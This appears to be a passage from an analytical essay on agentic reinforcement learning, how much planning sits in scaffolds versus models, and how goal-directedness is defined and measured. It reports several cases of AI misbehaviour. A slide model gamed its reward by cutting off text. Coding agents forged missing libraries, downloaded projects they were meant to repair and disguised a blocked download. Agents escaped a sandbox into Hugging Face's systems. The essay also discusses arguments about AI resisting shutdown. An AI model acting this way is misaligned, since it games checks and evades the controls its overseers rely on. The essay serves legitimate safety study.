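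GLM-5 scored about 20% higher on average than its predecessor, GLM-4.7, across eight benchmarks. The developers had also changed the architecture and pretraining, so this figure does not isolate the effect of agentic training. Scores can also depend heavily on the scaffold, even when the model's weights stay the same. GLM-5 scored 55.3% on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, when it could see its full history of tool results. The score rose to 62.0% when the scaffold kept only the five most recent results, and to 75.9% when the scaffold also used a rule for clearing the history.

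GLM-5's developers also trained a specialist model to make presentation slides. Its reward depended partly on measurements of the finished layout, and the model sometimes scored well by cutting off text that did not fit or by manipulating the spacing. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers did not intend. The developers closed the loopholes by changing the program that displayed the slides. After this training and some further filtering, the share of pages with the right proportions rose from 40% to 92%.

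Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an existing general model. It continued the model's pretraining on a large collection of code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real sessions in Cursor's editor, with the same tools. The tasks are common requests, such as debugging and adding features. The reward depends mainly on the quality of the finished code, including whether it is correct and concise. Smaller rewards and penalties cover style and communication, including a penalty for making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

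Cursor introduced some of these extra rewards because its developers, who were monitoring the training, noticed the model developing habits that nobody had asked for. It began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and at one point it stopped using any tool except the command line.

Cursor also charges the model for effort. The penalty is

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

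where $x$ is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ are constants that set the shape of the curve. The cost of a little more effort, the slope of this curve, is $(1+kx)^{-q}$, which falls as the job gets longer. To take convenient values, if $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, an extra unit of effort costs 1 at the start of a job but only 0.1 once the total has reached 99. Cursor wants quick answers to easy requests and patience with hard ones.

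This penalty bears on Drexler's claim that training for a limited task suppresses irrelevant planning as long as the objective penalizes resource use and side effects. Cursor does penalize resource use, and the model learned to be more efficient, for instance by making several tool calls at once. But the penalty is lowest on long jobs, where the model has the most room to plan about other things. It also applies only to the model's own effort, so a side effect outside the task goes unpenalized unless another part of the reward covers it.

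The finished model, Composer 2, scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, which draws on its engineers' real requests, while Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the scores were 61.7% and 47.3%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software repairs, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% when Cursor tested it, but its developers had reported 73.0% with their own setup, a score that would leave Composer 2 with almost no gain. The improvement is clearest on tasks and tools that resemble those in training. It reflects both reinforcement learning and the extra pretraining, and Cursor did not separate their effects for this model.

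Keye-VL-2.0, like GLM-5 and Composer 2, is trained by scoring whole trajectories. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes outcome rewards for software repairs, web searches and tool use in more than 150 simulated services. The update rule compares the probability of an entire attempt under the old and new weights, whereas GRPO compares the probability of each token separately.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) used GRPO to train a model with three billion parameters, far fewer than Composer 2's trillion, to answer questions by searching. The model made four attempts at each question, and an answer counted only if it matched the known one exactly. The share of correct answers on validation questions rose from 25.1% to 41.7%. Because the experiment compares the same model before and after training, reinforcement learning is a much more plausible explanation here than in the comparisons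 between commercial models.

Even a clean gain might mean either that training added new abilities or that it made the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. Several researchers have argued that reinforcement learning mostly does the latter. One way to check is to give the model several tries at each task and count the task as solved if any try succeeds. If training only improved reliability, this best-of-several score should stay flat while the average rises. On held-out tasks, Cursor found that both scores rose throughout training. This suggests that Composer 2 learned to solve problems it couldn't previously solve in the same number of tries, although Kimi K2.5 might also have solved them with many more.

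## Where planning happens: in the surrounding program or in the model

Reinforcement learning on whole tasks changes which part of a system chooses the next step. Suppose someone asks how old the architect of the Sydney Opera House was when the building opened. The answer takes about three searches, for the architect (Jørn Utzon), his year of birth (1918) and the year of the opening (1973), so he was 55. A careless search could easily return the page of Utzon's son Jan, who was born in 1944 and is also an architect. An engineer could build a system for such questions as a fixed workflow, as a prompted loop, or around a model trained to search.

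### One question, three designs

In a fixed workflow, the engineer writes the order of steps into the code, and the model doesn't choose what comes next. The program prompts the model to turn the question into search queries, runs them, passes the results back and prompts it for an answer. If a search returns Jan Utzon's page, the program continues and gives an answer of about 29, unless the engineer added a check. The run ends when the program reaches its last line. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agent designs have changed, describes early AI search services such as Perplexity this way. Google's first Deep Research product searched over several rounds, but its engineers still scripted the process.

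The prompted loop dates from 2022, when researchers introduced ReAct. The model is prompted to write a thought, then an action such as a search. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result as an "observation", and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer or the scaffold reaches its limit on rounds. The model now picks each step. On seeing 1944, it could write that this seems too late for someone who won the design competition in 1957, and search again. But nobody had trained it to catch such mistakes, so engineers added more prompting. In Reflexion, a method Hu and colleagues describe, the model writes a critique of a failed attempt and uses that critique in the next attempt.

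Sang and colleagues argue that a prompt only elicits this behavior. The examples in the prompt make text that follows their pattern more likely, they say, but the model hasn't learned which steps work, so the method tends to fail on unfamiliar problems. They probably overstate this weakness, since prompted models could often handle questions unlike their examples.

A model trained on whole tasks can run in almost the same loop. It reasons privately, requests a search, reads the result and reasons again within one continuous attempt, which is called interleaved reasoning. Sang and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 as the model that exemplified this, and OpenAI's deep research as the first research agent built on it. Such a model has probably seen many misleading pages in training, where attempts that caught the error scored higher than those that missed it. The model therefore picks the next step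 itself and usually notices such errors. It also normally ends the run by answering instead of requesting another tool, although the scaffold can stop it earlier.

A language model has no memory between calls, so it can use its earlier private reasoning after a search only if the surrounding program includes that reasoning in the next input. The model can then continue from where it left off, for instance having identified the right architect but still needing a birth date. Otherwise, it has only its query and the returned page, and must work out again why it searched for that page. Even when the model does all the planning, its plan is text that an ordinary program passes from one step to the next.

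The loop has hardly changed since 2022. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, compare language models using a scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, which they describe as "just a simple ReAct agent loop" with a command line. Its developers say it is about 100 lines of code. Reading the code would not reveal whether the model had learned to plan or was imitating a pattern in its prompt.

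The original prompting style, ReAct, may now even be a handicap. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares four scaffolds on 15 simulated customer-service tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 8 tasks with ReAct prompting and 11 with its built-in format for tool calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 7 and 10, and GPT-4o completed 6 and 10. Fifteen tasks with one attempt each is a very small sample, but ReAct came last for all three models.

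### Planning, tools and memory

Sang and colleagues describe the same shift in three abilities. Some early systems left planning to a separate program. In one called LLM+P, the language model translated a task into a formal language and a conventional planning program found the steps. Later systems prompted the model to reason step by step, and OpenAI's o1 then learned to do so through reinforcement learning. Tool use went from single requests that a program parsed and executed, through ReAct, to models that learn when a tool is worth calling. Memory has shifted least, since many systems still store past interactions in a database and retrieve them on demand. In a recent method called MemAct, however, the model learns to manage its own context, treating storage and retrieval as tools.

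The survey also puts the contrast in symbols, with $\pi_\theta$ again for the model's policy, $\pi_{\text{agent}}$ for the policy of the whole system and $a$ for its action. In the older designs

$$a = f_{\text{pipeline}}(\pi_\theta)$$

where $f_{\text{pipeline}}$ is the hand-written workflow or prompt that constrains what the model does. In the newer ones

$$\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$$

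so the system's policy simply is the model's. Taken literally, this is false. If the two policies were identical, changing how the scaffold trims the history could not have raised GLM-5's web-search score. The equation is better read as a direction of travel.

Developers can also confine the planning to one trained component. In Sang and colleagues' AI-SearchPlanner, a small trained model decides what to search for and a large model with frozen weights answers the question. Its designers wanted to avoid training both skills in a single loop. Only the small model learns to plan the search, so an engineer can at least identify which component does the planning.

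### Swapping the scaffold and swapping the model

If planning has moved into the model, changing the scaffold should matter less than it once did. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it used to matter, using public results from 2023 to 2025 on 500 software repairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the repairs depending on which of nine scaffolds it used, a range of 29.8 percentage points. In a statistical fit to a smaller set of entries, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 37.6 points and the best and worst models by 47.9.

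These entries were not a controlled experiment, and some teams surely worked harder than others. Three entries submitted on different dates used the same model and a scaffold of the same name, but completed 198, 277 and 314 repairs. Liu and colleagues also found that which of two scaffolds did better sometimes depended on the model, so subtracting a fixed amount for the scaffold from a score would not isolate the model's contribution.

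The gap in scores between scaffolds seems to have narrowed with later models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects coding scores that range from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range covers fewer scaffolds, which would narrow it anyway. With the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% and Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%.

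The best controlled comparison is *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks, for 5,778 attempts in all. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command still running after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the share of all tasks solved and, in brackets, the number solved from a harder set of 51.

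| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the choice of model 2.7%, and the task 32%. Most of the rest was variation between runs. The model's share would have been larger if one of the three models had been weak. High scores leave little room for a scaffold to help, but the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 changed little across scaffolds even on the harder tasks. Inkling, the weakest of the three, depended much more on its scaffold.

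Scaffolds built by AI companies for their own models don't clearly do better than simple ones. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in a plain loop in 50.7% of resamples of the results. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in METR's more elaborate scaffold in only 14.5% of resamples. METR notes that people mostly use the two products interactively, while its tests run without a person.

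Dan and colleagues and METR compared only scaffolds that run in a loop and leave the choice of steps largely to the model. Their results suggest that extra machinery around the loop adds little, but don't show how the same models would perform in a fixed workflow.

However, a badly matched scaffold can still prevent recent models from using much of what they have learned. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites evaluations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent, a scaffold designed for software repair, and 34% with a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12% with the same switch.

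In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on questions that often need several searches, like the one about the opera house. The scaffolds included a plain loop, one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that made the model write a complete plan before it got any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points across scaffolds and was lowest with the plain loop, while GPT-5.5's varied by only 6. The results did not support Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffolds.

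The 28-point figure leaves out runs that a software fault interrupted. Counting those runs as failures lowers it to 14. The plain loop also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds. Most importantly, Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to limit costs, so a scaffold that made a model write a plan was probably supplying some of the planning the model would otherwise have done in its own reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that planning helps with such questions, but weaker evidence about where the planning happens when reasoning is on.

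None of these comparisons separates planning from execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes experiments that tested execution alone by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Larger models still executed correctly for far more turns. Small differences in reliability compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error about 37% of the time, while one at 99.9% does so about 90% of the time. A better model would therefore improve a fixed workflow too, so part of the gain from swapping models doesn't depend on whether the program or the model does the planning.

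Records of how models spend their time are more direct evidence. Dan and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 spent between 30% and 58% of its time testing, building and checking code, depending on the scaffold. Inkling spent 42% to 51% of its time reading and searching. None of the scaffolds specified how to divide the time, so much of the division presumably comes from the models' weights. However, the wide range for GLM-5.3 means the scaffold also had some influence.

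How a failed run ends seems to depend more on the scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. With the Goose scaffold, failed runs most often ended because the model got stuck and stopped. With OpenHands, 6 runs of one model and 8 of the other ended with a plausible but wrong solution, which never happened with the other two scaffolds. Runs with OpenCode timed out more often, partly because it had no limit on turns. Each model's success rate differed by at most 8 percentage points across scaffolds, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

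### The 2023 forecast

In November 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argued that AI systems able to do long tasks would also behave as if they wanted things. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, replied by predicting that most real-world agency would come from scaffolding that directly prompted for it, such as a repeated cycle of planning, critique, execution and review, rather than from the language model itself.

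This was a reasonable interpretation of the systems of the time. ReAct and its successors worked this way, and scaffolds mattered nearly as much as models in the leaderboard entries that Liu and colleagues analyzed. But it has mostly failed as a forecast about coding agents. Mini-SWE-agent has no built-in cycle of planning and critique, yet Kimi K3 solves 97.5% of the tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* with it. Developers got models to plan and to recover from errors by training them on whole tasks.

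Starace's experiment fits the forecast better. Its planner, actor and rater closely resemble Turner's cycle, and they clearly helped the Claude models on harder questions. But the models had their reasoning switched off, which made them more like the models of 2023. METR tried a similar idea with reasoning models in a scaffold called Triframe, where one copy of the model advises, others propose actions and others rate them. Preliminary measurements suggested that Triframe helped GPT-5 but that Opus 4.5 did better with the plain loop.

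However, success rates measure competence, and Turner's forecast was about agency. Turner also expected that models could do long tasks while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4. A model that plans its own searches could still have no aim beyond answering the question in its prompt. The scaffold comparisons are evidence against Turner's view of where the planning comes from, but they don't settle whether Soares was right about wanting.

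### What the surrounding program still controls

Sang and colleagues write that the trained model "effectively becomes the system itself". This is nearly true of choosing steps, but the scaffold still carries out every tool call. It can therefore block a request, change it, refer it to a person, or stop calling the model.

The scaffold also determines which tools a model starts with, but a model with few tools can still do a lot. Mini-SWE-agent provides only a command line, which a capable model can use to build most other tools. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, some models that could not download a missing software library made a fake one and put it where the real one belonged, although no engineer had given them a tool for doing this.

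Permissions constrain a model more reliably than the choice of tools does. With open internet access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. These contacts stopped after Dan and colleagues blocked all traffic except to the model. In one run Gemini disguised a download request as permitted traffic, but the request was still blocked. The forged libraries passed the tests on the machine where the model had been working, but failed when the evaluators applied the model's changes to a clean copy. These controls worked because the model couldn't edit them, and they didn't require anyone to know what it was planning.

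Controlling the model's context gives the scaffold less control over planning, because the context informs the plan without fixing it. Claude Code's prompts encourage to-do lists for long tasks. METR describes a Claude Code run in which Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, realized at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model has a strong drive to tick items off a list. If so, the scaffold encouraged the model to write a list that the model's training then made hard to abandon.

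Budgets matter partly because models are poor at giving up. Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one. A model usually decides when it has finished, but a limit on time or turns may have to end a run that is making no progress.

When the model does the planning, reading the code around it no longer shows what the system will do. An engineer could list every step of the fixed workflow for the opera house question from its code, but the code of a trained search agent gives only the tools and the limits. Changing the model can change how the whole service works even if that code stays the same, so a safety review of the old version doesn't automatically cover the new one. Moving planning into the model also weakens the premise that agents appear only where someone assembles them. Someone still has to connect the model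 to a loop, but the loop is about 100 lines long and contains no plan.

A model can plan without taking over the surrounding program's powers or having goals that outlast the task, and a service built on such a model need not be an agent. For example, a firm that rents one to translate contracts can give it no tools and call it once per document. The model may reason through a difficult clause in several steps, but it cannot send a message, open a file or take a second turn. That would change if the firm later gave it a command line to look up legal terms.

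## What counts as pursuing a goal

Whether a model that plans its own steps is pursuing a goal depends partly on the definition. In the ordinary sense, a system pursues a goal if it chooses actions because of the results it expects and changes course when it meets obstacles. By this definition, a coding model that reruns its tests only out of habit is not pursuing a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) explains that psychologists distinguish habits from goal pursuit in people by asking whether the behavior depends on the value of its outcome. Someone acting from habit tends to carry on even when the outcome no longer matters to them.

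### Wanting in the behaviorist sense

Soares set this distinction aside in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), the post that prompted Turner's forecast. By Soares's definition, an AI system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever is happening inside it. The post gives the example of a blender that spits out the oranges someone put in it, crawls to the pantry, fills itself with apples and plugs itself in. We might well start talking about that blender's goals, though nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples.

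Soares thinks that the ability to do long tasks implies this kind of wanting, and that the connection is almost a tautology. A system doing a long task sees only part of the world, and events keep disrupting its plans. If it switched to a different target after each setback, it would rarely finish. A system that reliably finishes must therefore keep returning to the same target, which is what the definition means by wanting. Both the ability and the wanting come in degrees. A chess program has some of each, since it steers the board toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays.

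Soares's second claim is that the target need not be the one the developers trained for, and he admits that he argues for it even less than for the first. Natural selection favored humans who left many descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. Soares concludes that a sufficiently capable system could end up with a target nobody chose, and that it would treat people trying to shut it down as one more obstacle.

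The first claim is easy to accept for current coding models, which fix many different faults until the tests pass and recover from many kinds of error along the way. The conclusion about shutdown needs much more support. Commenters on the post pointed out that if a system pursues a goal when its prompt asks for it, a user can change the goal by changing the prompt. Defenders replied that this would still be wanting, though a very safe kind. Both sides seem right, so Soares's definition covers systems that differ in what matters most for safety, which is whether a user can change their goals. A critical review below the post adds that a system could also want to act with integrity, and want it strongly enough to override its task.

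### Goal agnosticism

One of the commenters proposed a name, "goal agnosticism", for systems whose aims depend entirely on their input. The same writer's *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* sets two conditions for it:

1. The system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. It favors only certain outputs for certain inputs.
2. A random sample of its behavior has a negligible chance of containing a dangerously capable optimizer that resists correction.

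The first condition alone is too easy to meet. The *FAQ* describes a machine with a switch. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. It has no preference about the world that holds in both positions, so it meets the first condition even though one of its two settings is catastrophic.

A goal-agnostic system can still play chess to win. When a model that predicts text continues the record of a strong player's game, it is useful to describe the player it imitates as having preferences about the board. Given the start of a recipe, the same model continues the recipe. The writer thinks that training on prediction strongly favors systems like this. For example, a model might learn to predict both chess and antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. If the preference for losing pieces carries over into ordinary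 chess, the model predicts the wrong move and training corrects it. Hardly any preference about the world would help with every prediction across very varied text, so training should leave only preferences that depend on the context.

Training on sparse, distant rewards removes this protection. The *FAQ* compares two ways of teaching a simulated two-legged figure to move. One scores every movement, partly on how closely it resembles human motion. The other gives 100 points if the figure ever gets far enough in one direction and nothing otherwise, so the figure might learn to flop like a fish or exploit a software bug that launches it sideways at Mach 7. In the discussion of Soares's post, the writer argued that prediction heavily constrains most pretrained language models to fit the definition, but that nothing similar constrains agents trained on sparse or distant rewards.

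Outcome rewards in agentic reinforcement learning are sparse in this way, since a single score may cover dozens of steps. That does not show that the training produces unconditional preferences, because the model starts from pretraining and every task comes with its own instruction. A preference for passing astropy's tests would be useless in a web search, so training on both kinds of task should keep it conditional, much as with chess and antichess. But some preferences, such as one for high scores or for access to more tools, could help with almost every task, and the argument from leakage gives no reason to expect training to remove them.

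### Measuring goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is ideal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

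They turn this into an experiment. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares, with a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. It can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The experimenters then change the odds so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it now goes left, its choice depended on where its movements would take it. Their algorithm makes such changes one at a time and uses the responses to identify which parts of a system are decisions and what those decisions are for.

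A thermostat fails this test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy stops adapting when training ends.

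That verdict fits the systems of 2022 better than it fits a coding model. If a project's instructions warned that the test command now deletes the customer database, a good coding model would probably stop running the tests, even though its weights had not changed. A model that tested after every edit merely out of habit would keep running them. Stopping meets the definition because the model is adapting to news about what its actions do.

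MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no test with a number. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behavior. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a proposed goal predicts the system's choices than random guessing does:

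$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log q(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, and $U$ is the utility function that expresses the proposed goal. The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system can observe when it makes a decision, and $|D|$ is the number of options it has. Each candidate policy $q$ is the most random policy that achieves a given level of skill at the goal, and the candidates cover every level. The formula uses the candidate that best predicts the system.

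Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best candidate moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess between two options, it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because their movements are equally predictable from the cheese's location.

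Scores add up over decisions, so a mouse that gets ten separate choices of this kind right scores 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the behavior is directed at the goal. Success at a long and difficult task gives a lot of evidence, which fits Soares's view. Success at an easy task gives little, and when MacDermott's team made the target in a small grid larger and so easier to reach, the score of a perfect policy fell.

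A goal-directedness score depends heavily on which effects the experimenter measures. If any utility function over a model's own output is allowed, every deterministic model counts as perfectly directed at producing the text it produces, which is uninformative. If the model is pursuing something the experimenter did not think of, the score can be misleadingly low. The score also applies only to the situations the experimenter observed.

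Neither MEG nor the test in *Discovering Agents* separates willingness from ability, so a coding model that can't repair astropy may look like one that isn't trying. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the share of its relevant ability that a model uses for the task it was given. They subtract the score of random actions from the model's score, then divide by the gap between random actions and full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. If random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 18 cm, and the model manages 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. Everitt and colleagues estimate the 18 cm by testing the measuring skill on its own. As a check, they had models build a tower that fell partway through construction,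 and recorded whether the models started again or gave up.

By design, this method covers only goals stated in the prompt. A model could score 1 and still have aims of its own, or score badly because of them. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to give short answers, which would conflict with taking many careful measurements.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any measure of this kind can be objective. They ask whether a mouse going after a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a coding model might be aiming to fix the fault or only to make the tests pass, and on most jobs both goals lead to the same actions. They also object that the usual formal models contain a single agent in an otherwise random world. When two mice respond to each other's choices,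 the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, which makes these measures harder to apply to services that call on other services.

This objection is convincing against anyone who claims to have found the one true goal of a system. It is less convincing against experiments that distinguish between two particular candidate goals. For example, an experimenter can give a model tests that a wrong repair would pass and see whether the model stops after making that repair.

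Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an experiment of this sort in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate grids drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. The runs with the door could not have revealed this attraction, because fetching the key there looked like a step toward opening the door. The researchers also looked inside the model, partly because a system with hidden aims might behave well whenever doing so served those aims. They could decode a rough map of the grid and some of the planned moves, which broadly matched what the model did.

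### Four properties that "agentic" runs together

People who disagree about whether a model is agentic often have different properties in mind. At least four are worth separating:

- Persistence within a task means that the system keeps working toward a result when something goes wrong.
- Breadth is how much of the world the system tries to affect.
- Carry-over means that an aim from training or from an earlier task shapes what the system does in a different task, where nobody asked for it.
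- Acting unasked means starting work without a new instruction.

Soares's definition and the falling tower are mainly about persistence. Goal agnosticism is about carry-over, since a system whose preference holds for every input brings that preference to every task. The table shows how six cases score on all four properties.

| System | Persistence within a task | Breadth of effects sought | Carry-over between tasks | Acting unasked |
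|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Some | Temperature of one room | None | Yes |
| Chess program | High | The board | None | No |
| Dedicated translation model | Very little | One text | None | No |
| Coding model in mid-task | High | The project, sometimes more | Unknown | Chooses steps, not tasks |
| Same model with no prompt | None | None | Unknown, but inactive | No |
| Model with lasting memory | High, even across runs | Depends on the project | Yes, through its notes | Only if a program keeps calling it |

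The thermostat switches the heating on at three in the morning without being asked, so acting unasked takes very little sophistication. The chess program is far more persistent, but its efforts are confined to the game, so it will do nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board. The coding model's efforts are less confined. In the tests described earlier, some models forged a missing software library and others tried to download the project they were supposed to repair. These actions still served the task, which suggests that a persistent system can seek a wider range of effects when the obvious methods fail.

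A model with no prompt computes nothing, so a more informative case is a model that a program keeps calling without giving it a task. Szeider (2025), *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six models this way, running each three times for ten cycles. After each cycle, the program called the model again with its earlier messages and a private note it had written to itself. The model could also store memories and write to an operator, but nothing else. Szeider told the model in its prompt that it had no task and could do what it wanted.

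GPT-5 and o3 immediately set themselves projects in all their runs. In one run, o3 took up the subject of ant colonies, invented an optimization algorithm with "negative pheromones", wrote a program to test it, and spent the last cycle looking for bugs by reasoning, since it could not run code. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote about its own nature in all three of its runs.

An aim can last well beyond a single call if the program stores it. An operator can easily control this carry-over by reading the notes and deleting them. The experiment is much weaker evidence that models act unasked, because the prompt also described the model as built for exploration and told it to choose what to explore. Szeider set the randomness low for most of the models, which would make repeated runs similar even if the consistency of some models also reflects tendencies in their weights, as it may.

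### Evolved goals and software targets

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that we use the word "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that hold in every context and come with a sense of self and a deep urge to survive, while software has narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. Like Drexler, Boudry traces the difference to natural selection. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings understands nothing, but its genes benefit from the deception because they spread when it works. A language model in use gains nothing comparable from deceiving someone, because its future copies do not depend on whether the deception works. Boudry concludes that such a model shows only the appearance of deception, and that it would stay idle forever without a request.

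The usual reply is that risk depends on behavior. Boudry quotes a version from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which defends talk of AI motivations as "useful and predictive". Soares's definition doesn't refer to inner states, so it avoids the dispute. Readers of Boudry's essay pointed to the 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security problem would have been the same whether or not the agents had interests in the biological sense. Boudry accepts part of this, writing that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough and that a virus can do great harm without wanting anything.

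Boudry's distinction is still useful for predicting whether a model's aims carry over between contexts. If software targets depend on context, a model's aims should change with its instructions. The argument from evolution makes a basic survival drive less likely, but it doesn't rule out other lasting aims. Boudry writes that AI systems want nothing beyond what someone has programmed into them, but nobody programmed GLM-5's slide-making model to cut off text that didn't fit. A model could also protect its own operation during a long job because the job requires it, with no urge to survive afterward.

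### Which property the services premise rules out

Drexler's premise allows components to be persistent and to act without being asked. Responsive agency allows for plenty of persistence, which a repair service needs to keep working after the first error message. A service that monitors a power station has to respond to a fault without waiting for a request, and its operators decide whether to leave it running.

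Breadth has more to do with how much harm a system can cause. A persistent system with a broad task and wide access could do a great deal of damage in a single run. But some client asked for the broad task, and some engineer granted the wide access. Drexler always expected people to be able to build broad agents this way.

The premise does require carry-over to be absent, at least for aims about the outside world. The translator in the table is the dedicated kind that Drexler described in 2019. If a firm has the coding model translate its contracts instead, the entry under carry-over changes from "none" to "unknown". Persistence will hardly matter in a service that finishes after one call, but an aim that nobody at the firm chose could still carry over to the new task and influence how the model translates a clause.

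Some dispositions that carry over between tasks are deliberate and mostly harmless. Developers train models to be honest and helpful whatever the task, and these dispositions largely concern how the model does its work. The services model can accommodate a translator that is always polite, but not one that also favors gaining access to more computers or staying in operation, whatever its instructions. The premise therefore needs roughly the first condition of goal agnosticism, that the component has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. High scores on a single task can't establish this. Experimenters would have to give the same model many unrelated tasks, including some where the suspected aim conflicts with the instruction, and check whether it keeps producing a result that nobody requested.

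## Why outcome rewards might select for goal pursuit

In his 2019 report, Drexler distinguished the system that carries out reinforcement learning from the agent it produces. The training system uses rewards to adjust the agent's parameters, but the agent need not represent those rewards, so it need not want them.

Turner made much the same case in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), a year before the forecast about scaffolds. In an algorithm such as GRPO, the reward is a number that the training program uses to compute an update after an attempt has ended, although the word suggests something the learner receives and enjoys. The update strengthens whatever computations led to the successful actions, which Turner compared to chiseling patterns into the network. A robot rewarded for tidying up might acquire a circuit that reaches for trash whenever trash appears in the middle of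 its camera image. That circuit would work just as well if the robot didn't know it was being scored.

Turner's argument is right about the mechanism, and it refutes the inference that a model must want reward because reward shaped it. Turner also expected that trained models would not come to care mainly about reward, but the mechanism alone doesn't show this. If a model thinks about how a grader will judge its work, and this thinking leads to high scores, the same mechanism will strengthen the thinking.

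The argument for worry is that patterns of thought that lead to high scores gain influence over a model, and that varied training favors patterns that help on many tasks over those that help on only one. Choosing actions for their expected results, perhaps including their expected score, is one such pattern. Once it dominates, the argument goes, it also operates on tasks outside the training. Only this last step conflicts with the services model, which allows for determined behavior within a task but not for an aim that no client chose.

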